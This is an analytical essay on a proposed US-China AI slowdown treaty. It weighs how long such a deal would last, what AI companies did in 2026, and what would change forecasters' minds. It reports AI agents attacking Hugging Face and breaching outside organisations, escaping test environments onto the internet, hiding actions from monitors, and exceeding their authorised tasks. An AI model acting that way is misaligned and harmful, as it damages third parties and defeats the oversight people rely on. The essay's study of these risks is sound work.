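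The Iran deal broke down even though its inspections worked. UN inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed them about a year later. The devices that Plan A would put in data centres would do much the same job as the inspectors' cameras and seals, but a deal struck in 2029 would also have to survive the American elections of 2032 and 2036. Senate approval wouldn't guarantee that, because presidents withdrew from ratified arms treaties with Moscow in 2002 and 2019. Plan A does have the advantage over the Iran deal that it would limit both countries, so a president who withdrew would also free China from its limits.

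The Soviet Union showed that a state can sign an arms treaty and secretly break it. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, it expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and included institutes that also did civilian work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the plant but had no right to inspect it. A defector described the programme in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

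Developing AI algorithms is much more like biological research than like building missiles, because researchers can do it in ordinary buildings and the same work has harmless uses. Inspectors would therefore probably find it easier to count China's chips than to find a forbidden training method. Plan A would make companies publish their research, but a secret project wouldn't comply. Such a project would still need chips, which Soviet biologists didn't, so counting chips would give inspectors another chance to find it.

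The Montreal Protocol worked partly because few companies made ozone-depleting chemicals and because members stopped trading them with countries that hadn't joined. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. Governments could similarly restrict chip sales to countries outside an AI agreement, which would struggle to make their own.

The protocol survived a serious breach. In 2018 atmospheric scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for about five years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. China can evidently correct a violation after outsiders expose it, at least when little is at stake.

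But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators. Nobody has an equally profitable substitute for more capable AI. CFCs also gave no country a military advantage, and algorithms can't be detected by sampling the air, as CFC emissions can.

### How long a deal is likely to last

Small yearly risks add up over a decade. If a deal has a chance p of collapsing in any year, the chance that it survives n years is

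(1 − p)^n

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 90 percent | 82 percent | 55 percent |
| 5 percent | 77 percent | 60 percent | 21 percent |
| 10 percent | 59 percent | 35 percent | 4 percent |
| 20 percent | 33 percent | 11 percent | 0.1 percent |

Lifland estimates a 35 to 40 percent chance that an international slowdown would break down or badly weaken within five years, or about 8 to 10 percent a year. If that rate continued, a deal that began in 2029 would have a 33 to 39 percent chance of reaching 2040 without doing either. On these figures, even if governments adopted Plan A, it would more likely than not fail before 2040, the date in its title.

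The real risk would vary from year to year. It would probably rise after elections and during quarrels over Taiwan, and fall as inspectors and officials got used to working together. It might rise again near the end, when both countries had huge stocks of chips and AI as good as top experts.

A deal that failed after six years would still have allowed six years of safety research. Greenblatt thinks verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot even if governments carried out the rest badly. But a collapse in 2035 could start a faster race than the one the deal had prevented, because of the dry tinder that worries Davidson. A short-lived treaty limiting warheads carried less of this danger, since it left fewer weapons than there would otherwise have been.

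The thirty-year column matters more for an indefinite halt. Even with a 2 percent chance of collapse each year, a halt has only slightly better than an even chance of lasting thirty years. Its supporters therefore need either a deal far more durable than most arms treaties or a way to make AI safe well before then.

### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic began the year with a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped it in February. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The original pledge would have been hardest to keep when competitors were close.

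More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP suggests that officials use their talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

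OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in August, after accidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Axios, OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It halted external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

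On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

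Admitting evaluators could make a later slowdown easier to check, but it doesn't slow AI development. Coordination among the companies would, but none of them has announced a common limit on its pace.

A week after the essay, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them break out of their test environments and reach the internet. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws, and it resumed training on 1 October.

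OpenAI announced the restart of its frontier AI training on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. A company that paused under a treaty would have to let inspectors check both the fixes and the date of the restart.

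OpenAI also gave up very little time. Eleven days is about a twentieth of the seven-month lead American models have over Chinese ones, and about a tenth of one doubling if AI's time horizon doubles every four months. OpenAI took a larger commercial risk when, according to the Wall Street Journal, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed to stay reliably within its authorised tasks.

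### Kokotajlo's testimony

On 30 September, while that pause was still in force, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee about rogue AI. He put the chance that AI companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). About a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he expected an automated company to have swarms hundreds of times larger. Its human staff would be like a board of directors who depend on the AI to explain what it is doing.

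He gave three reasons why AI with bad goals will become harder to notice. AI systems increasingly know when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming harder to follow, and they are getting better at hacking, which could help them hide evidence. He asked companies to be much more open. METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had spent six days there.

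Treaty inspectors would face these problems too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the same hearing that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that people couldn't fully understand. He said nobody has a reliable way to monitor such a system. Inspectors could still count its chips, but would find it harder to judge whether the model was safe enough to train further.

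*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the senators worried most about China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, a Republican. Gary Peters, a Democrat, feared that the United States would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that a government which tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. His doubt is reasonable for deployment in China, but Beijing could restrict what the public uses and still let laboratories race. Ernst's objection applies to a pause by one country and is an argument for Plan A.

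Kokotajlo said that Amodei, Altman and Musk all agreed on the need to slow down but "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet". He proposed judging whether they mean it by whether progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI visibly slows. METR's November report on Anthropic found the opposite, though it was too early for promises made in September to have had much effect.

### Washington and Beijing

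On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, and the same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

Trump had already started talks with Xi Jinping. After their summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments published slightly different versions, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American version has a "Super Intelligence" dialogue meeting by November, and the Chinese version has an "AI Dialogue"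 meeting in November.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then both would have to agree on which incidents deserve a call. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said at the Senate hearing that many incidents may never become public, so the United States isn't ready for the first step. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

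Before Trump and Xi met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he wanted them to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and set up a direct line for serious incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue or whether the direct line is working.

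Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying this would apply to any major military operation. The agreement goes further than Xi's 2024 statement with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer considered a target or just pressed a button.

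In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But the next day in Washington, he said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". WGCU reports that he gave no details or timetable. A president who dislikes global rules might still accept a deal between two countries, which is how Plan A starts.

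But at the same briefing, Trump promised to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, whereas Plan A would put America's new ones in Mongolia. On 16 November his Commerce Department had also restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and the Chinese foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said American companies had to keep their technological lead. Critics who say Washington insists on leading are right about its present policy.

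The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks will test whether the two governments can keep cooperating on the dangers of AI while they fight over trade and other issues.

### Which steps were binding or costly

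A promise is better evidence of restraint if someone can enforce it, or if keeping it means giving something up. The table does not include the domestic laws discussed earlier.

| Step in 2026 | Binding | Cost | Accident beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August | No | Two weeks of some training, and a delayed large run | Attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's pause in August | No | Several weeks of some tests and training | Breaches of three organisations |
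| OpenAI's pause in September | No | 11 days of training its best models | Model reached the internet |
| OpenAI's shelved release | No | Lost sales, probably the largest cost here | Failures in internal tests |
| Promises of embedded evaluators | No | Small so far | Came after the summer's accidents |
| White House accord | No | Small | Came after the summer's accidents |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | Small | Came after the summer's accidents |
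| Agreement on military AI | No known enforcement | Unknown | No direct trigger |
| American chip rule of 16 November | Yes | Lost business for chip and cloud companies | No |

The acts of restraint that required sacrifice all followed something going wrong, and each company decided alone when to stop and restart. This partly supports Mowshowitz's view that alarming events make possible what was impossible before, but it also suggests that restraint fades soon after the immediate fault is repaired. The only legally binding step in the table restrains a rival, and neither government has yet accepted a limit on how capable its own country's AI may become.

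## What would move a person from one view to the other

Buterin thinks that whether Washington or Beijing should accept such a limit depends mostly on how fast AI will improve and how much it will change things. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a July 2026 post in which he says that the scenario's authors and its critics have "totally incompatible worldviews" on this. Every path in AI 2040 leads to superintelligence by 2040 unless governments make an enormous effort to stop it. The critics call the plan naive about coordination and a threat to freedom. But they don't consider it naive to assume that superintelligence will turn out well by itself, and they don't seem to worry that it could also concentrate power.

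Buterin thinks the critics' attitude makes complete sense if AI is a normal technology, but no sense if superintelligence is possible by 2030 and almost certain by 2040. He doesn't know which case is true. He thinks Plan A is naive, but would lean towards it in the second case because every alternative would be "naive squared".

### Is the dispute really about dates?

One of the scenario's authors largely agrees with Buterin. In the discussion below *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, this author says the central disagreement is whether AI much smarter than people is real, and that almost everything else follows from it. The author adds that people like to say they disagree about real-world bottlenecks, but usually turn out to expect weaker AI. The author is imagining vast numbers of AIs thinking 100 or 1,000 times as fast as people, and doesn't see how anyone who expects such AI could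 think it would change little.

A reader of the exchange had the opposite experience, finding that people accused of not believing in superintelligence usually accept the claims about raw capabilities and disagree about what AI could do with them. Lee similarly thinks the two camps have different intuitions about how much power intelligence gives. For example, two people might both expect AI to design better chips than the best engineers by 2031, but one expects the new chips to fill data centres a year later, while the other expects the factories to take until 2036. Asking them only when AI will surpass the engineers would not reveal this disagreement.

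Krier instead says that reactions to proposals about advanced AI depend less on how seriously people take the technology than on whether they most fear AI, companies or governments. Mowshowitz answers that the reaction ought to depend on whether someone expects superintelligence. A person who thinks AI will reach human level and then improve slowly can reasonably judge every proposal by how a government might abuse it. He also suspects that some people doubt superintelligence because they want to keep worrying about governments. That may be true, but a critic could as easily say that people who already fear AI want to believe in early dates, and neither accusation helps anyone estimate when superintelligence will arrive.

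Krier also says that asking whether he believes in superintelligence misses the point. He doubts that superhuman capability has to come as a single entity with its own drives. It might come as thousands of services that each do one job and have no drives. The AI Futures Project replies that its scenario contains many AIs with many different goals, and that people inside AI companies talk about an AI's motivations because this helps them predict its behavior. The reply answers Krier's point about a single entity better than his point about drives, and the point about drives matters more for the risk of takeover.

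Some people expect superintelligence and still don't support Plan A. Mowshowitz says he isn't endorsing it, only asking for serious work on it. Soares would rather halt, because he expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers, but he thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders stop. Another commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that millions of AIs as good as top experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, so the plan couldn't hold it back until 2040. One critic mentioned earlier is more afraid of government control of AI because they expect AI to become so powerful.

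Mowshowitz agrees with a critic that Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to need it and easy enough for people to solve before the deal unravels. If alignment took six months of work, a company with a modest lead might manage it alone, but if it took fifty years, Plan A's extra decade wouldn't be enough. Two people who expect superintelligence at the same date can therefore disagree about the plan because they have different guesses about how hard alignment is.

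Others doubt that a delay would teach researchers much. Aventine quotes the blogger Nicholas Decker, who compares a pause for alignment research to giving up flying so that planes never crash. He doubts that anyone can align a technology that doesn't exist yet by theorising about it. This is a good objection to stopping now, but it is weaker against Plan A, which would let researchers study AI as capable as the best human experts before anyone built something stronger.

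A person can also want a slowdown without expecting superintelligence. One of Mowshowitz's readers suggests that a pause could prevent mass cyberattacks while governments negotiate. So Buterin's question settles the matter mainly for people confident that superintelligence is far away and not very worried about earlier AI. Someone who expects superintelligence soon still has to decide how hard alignment is, whether the deal would hold, and whom to trust with it.

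### How sure does someone have to be?

Someone as uncertain as Buterin can still compare the cost of acting needlessly with the cost of failing to act. The following rule is an illustration. Let p be the probability that superintelligence is near, g the gain from a slowdown if it is, and c the loss from a slowdown if it isn't, in the same units. The slowdown is worth it when

p × g > (1 − p) × c

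which is the same as

p > c / (c + g)

Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover imply that g is 0.47 when Plan A is compared with the race, and 0.27 when it is compared with domestic regulation. If we used Greenblatt's lower risk for the race and kept Lifland's risk for Plan A, g would be only 0.17.

Nobody has measured c, which includes lost growth, lost privacy and the dangers of new government powers. Setting it at 0.05 means a needless Plan A would be as bad as a 5-percentage-point rise in the chance of a takeover. The table gives the lowest probability of superintelligence arriving soon that would justify Plan A.

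| Loss if superintelligence isn't near | Compared with a race, Lifland's figures (g = 0.47) | Compared with domestic regulation (g = 0.27) | Compared with a race, Greenblatt's lower risk (g = 0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 percent | 16 percent | 23 percent |
| 0.2 | 30 percent | 43 percent | 54 percent |
| 0.5 | 52 percent | 65 percent | 75 percent |

Suppose three people all put the chance that superintelligence is near at 40 percent but disagree about c, the harm a needless Plan A would do. The first puts c at 0.05 and supports Plan A in every column. The second, who cares a great deal about privacy and limited government, puts it at 0.5 and opposes Plan A in every column. The third puts it at 0.2 and, on Lifland's figures, prefers Plan A to a race but prefers domestic regulation to Plan A. (For that last comparison, c should include only the harm Plan A does beyond that of domestic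 regulation.) They could argue about time horizons without finding out that they disagree because of c.

Lifland's figures leave out some harms that would occur even if superintelligence were near. If Krier is right that the treaty's machinery invites tyranny, then g, the gain over a race, is too high. Suppose the treaty added 30 percentage points to the risk of an equally bad political outcome. The gain would fall from 0.47 to 0.17. With a harm of 0.2 if superintelligence is not near, the confidence in near dates needed to justify the plan would rise from 30 to 54 percent. If the treaty added 47 points of risk, no degree of confidence would justify the plan.

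Mowshowitz thinks it is far from obvious that Plan A's downsides are small enough to justify it even at a modest probability of superintelligence. He thinks those downsides would be real whether or not superintelligence was coming, and he says that carrying out the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence wasn't coming before 2050.

The rule also treats the choice as now or never. A government near the threshold could instead pay for inspection devices this year and decide about a treaty next year, when it knows more. Waiting is sensible if AI develops slowly, but a one-year takeoff could be over before the government decides.

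### Triggers agreed in advance

Buterin proposes that the two sides agree now on a list of events that would mean something serious is happening, such as super-pandemics, unemployment above 25 percent, or attacks by small autonomous killer drones. If enough of them happened within an agreed period, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown. Critics of Plan A would accept because they don't expect the events to happen, and its supporters because they do. Whichever side was right would gain credibility.

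Mowshowitz would love such a deal if it were credible. But he asks who would make it and why anyone would expect the parties to honour it, since companies and governments have crossed many earlier red lines with almost no hesitation. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause is a recent example.

Writing the triggers into law would help somewhat. In 1985 Congress set yearly limits on the federal deficit and ordered automatic spending cuts if the deficit exceeded them. Two years later the limits had become too painful to meet, so Congress raised them. Legislators could weaken an AI trigger in the same way, but they would at least have to vote on it in public.

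Unemployment would be a poor trigger even if the parties kept their word. American unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933 and nearly 15 percent in April 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. On AI 2040's default path, takeoff happens mostly inside a company and lasts about a year, so superintelligence might arrive before unemployment got that high. Plan A could also set off the trigger, because even with the slowdown, only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

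A measure of how fast AI research is going would give an earlier warning. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is close to what Buterin wants, but Cotra and Anthropic disagree about whether the company has already reached it. If the company that has to slow down also decides whether it has reached the threshold, its critics will have good reason to doubt its decision.

Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AI that might plausibly want to do harm. He would also need a believable model in which software alone could produce a runaway or something close to one. Mowshowitz doesn't think this request can be both sincere and self-aware. He says many good models already allow a runaway, and that in his experience people who make such requests change their conditions once someone meets them.

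That is too harsh on Naam, who has been more specific than most critics. He thinks the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, so a measurement could prove him wrong. Mowshowitz has a better point about the word "alone", since a takeoff that also depended on more chips could be just as dangerous, and takeoff in AI 2040 does depend on them. Naam demands a software-only model and all three kinds of evidence, which may be more proof than the decision requires.

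### Two months of looking for a crux

To find out what would change people's minds about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 who disagreed about whether it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation wouldn't recover for at least a million years. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

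For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all answerable by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of catastrophe.

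In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that most participants revised their forecasts but that the two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the political attention AI had received since GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments.

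The question expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the outside world. For a typical pair, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5 percent.

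A positive finding would move Blake and Yael further apart. Yael's estimate would rise from 22.9 to 30.5 percent while Blake's would barely move from 0.2 percent, leaving a gap of about 30 points. A negative finding would shrink the gap to about 19 points because Yael's estimate would fall. Answering the question would bring them closer on average only because both think a negative finding is more likely.

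A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't also think there is more than a 10 percent chance that new evidence will raise that estimate to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent risk already amounts to 0.1 percent. Sceptics therefore have to consider a large increase in their estimate unlikely. The median sceptic thought there was only a 1 percent chance that evaluators would find the dangerous abilities, but would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1 percent, if they did.

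The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or AI that sought power. The median member of either group would not change their view based on whether American growth averaged at least 4 percent a year until 2030. For both groups, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about five named alignment researchers, including Ngo and Soares. Participants probably treated such a change of mind as a sign that good evidence had turned up, but the result also suggests that each side would distrust evidence that persuaded only the other.

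People may not know what will persuade them. Concerned participants often said new policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, yet several lowered their forecasts during the study because politicians had started to pay attention. They also estimated the chance of catastrophe if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median estimate was 37 percent when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17 percent when they spent about an hour, and the second figure was lower than if the events never happened. Some of them may have expected such disasters to frighten governments into acting. Buterin's triggers have the same problem, since supporters of a slowdown could disagree about whether a disaster made the future look worse.

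The study only partly supports Buterin's diagnosis. As Lee would predict, the two groups agreed fairly well about when AI would become capable but not about when it would be in charge. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would beat people in more than 95 percent of economically important fields by 2100. But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups differed on how well society would respond to danger, which is again the question of human coordination.

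This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed, and it covered extinction by 2100, not superintelligence by 2030 or the merits of a treaty. Most of its questions are still open, because the events they describe could still happen before the end of 2030. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle the best crux by itself, since evaluators would have to conclude that AI had all three abilities.

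The institute's earlier tournament, from which it recruited the sceptics, produced a clearer result. In 2022 superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent chance to benchmark results that then happened. These errors are a reason to give superforecasters' dates for AI's abilities less weight. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because forecasters can underestimate AI's progress in maths and still be right that humanity would be hard to wipe out.

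### What the two camps already agree on

Something similar happened with *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop that looked for strong disagreements about the near future, and they were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement with Larsen, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

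The statement's conclusions depend on whether AI becomes what its signatories call strong AGI, meaning AI that learns, adapts, works alone and cooperates at least as well as the best people. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until then, and that when it automates one part of a job or of AI research, people will move to the parts that remain. They also agree that strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed or stopped being useful in that case.

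Much of the evidence people argue about fits both views, including the test scores that enthusiasts celebrate and the failed flight bookings that sceptics laugh at. Both sides thought AI might match expert scores on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including a set of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 percent on its standard setup in September 2026. Both sides also thought AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029.

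Both sides also agree on a fair amount of policy. They want outside audits, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government, and they don't want today's AI to control critical systems. They think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and want governments to watch for one. A reader who can't decide between the two views could support all of these policies now.

The two sides disagree mainly about recursive self-improvement. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects it to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce AI capable enough to make its opponents' calculations irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor think a lack of real-world data and other outside obstacles would limit it. But they have written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so both sides have named the same event as a test.

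In 2025 this event was too distant to help. All the signatories expected strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029 and the world in early 2029 would still look much as it did in 2025. Since METR's November report, the AI Futures Project's forecasters have expected AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027 if nobody slows development. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled is also hard to reconcile with the joint statement's prediction that partial automation wouldn't speed up research dramatically. If the same people held their workshop again, they might well find the near-term disagreement they were looking for.

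### What to watch from 2027 to 2030

An observation is useful if it is much more likely under one view than under the other. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that superintelligence is near. The reader puts the chance that a company will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at 60 percent if superintelligence is near and 5 percent if it isn't. If a company does it, the reader's estimate that superintelligence is near should rise to 89 percent. If none does, the estimate should fall to 22 percent. With a cost of 0.2 and Lifland's gain over a race, the threshold for supporting Plan A was 30 percent, so the fall would take the reader from supporting the plan to opposing it.

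By comparison, AI that still can't book flights reliably in 2029 would be weak evidence that superintelligence isn't near. A reader who thinks this failure is 60 percent likely if superintelligence is near and 80 percent likely if it isn't should lower their probability that it is near only from 40 percent to 33 percent, and would still support the plan.

The table applies the same test informally to other observations. Some are evidence about whether a deal is possible or who would abuse it, which should change a person's view of Plan A but not their forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

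| Observation | Which way it should move a reader | How ambiguous it is |
|---|---|---|
| A company automates its AI research and outside evaluators confirm it | Strongly towards early superintelligence | Low if the evaluators can publish their evidence |
| No company has done so by the end of 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed down | Towards the critics' later dates | Fairly low, unless a company is hiding its progress |
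| Each extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by more than about 15 percent | Towards a runaway, and towards meeting part of Naam's test | Medium, because staff overrate their tools and the threshold is uncertain |
| AI reaches expert scores on the remaining standard tests | Hardly at all | High, because both camps expect it |
| AI still makes basic mistakes on everyday tasks in 2029 | Hardly at all | High, because both camps think it quite possible |
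| Unemployment passes 25 percent while output grows quickly | Towards fast diffusion | Low about diffusion, but it may come too late to be a warning |
| Jobs and growth look ordinary through 2029 | Slightly towards the critics | High, because a takeoff inside a company needs little diffusion |
| AI copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown outside a test | Towards greater danger from AI | Medium, because quick containment would also be good news about institutions |
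| Evaluators look hard for those abilities until the end of 2030 and don't find them | Towards less danger from AI | Medium, because a capable AI might hide them |
| A court or regulator stops a major training run and the company obeys | Towards trust in dispersed adjustment | Medium, because rivals may carry on |
| American and Chinese inspectors regularly enter each other's data centres | Towards Plan A being achievable | Low if they can check chips and training, high if the visits are ceremonial |
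| A government uses AI monitoring against journalists or opponents | Towards the fear of concentrated control | Low about the abuse, high about whether a race would be worse |
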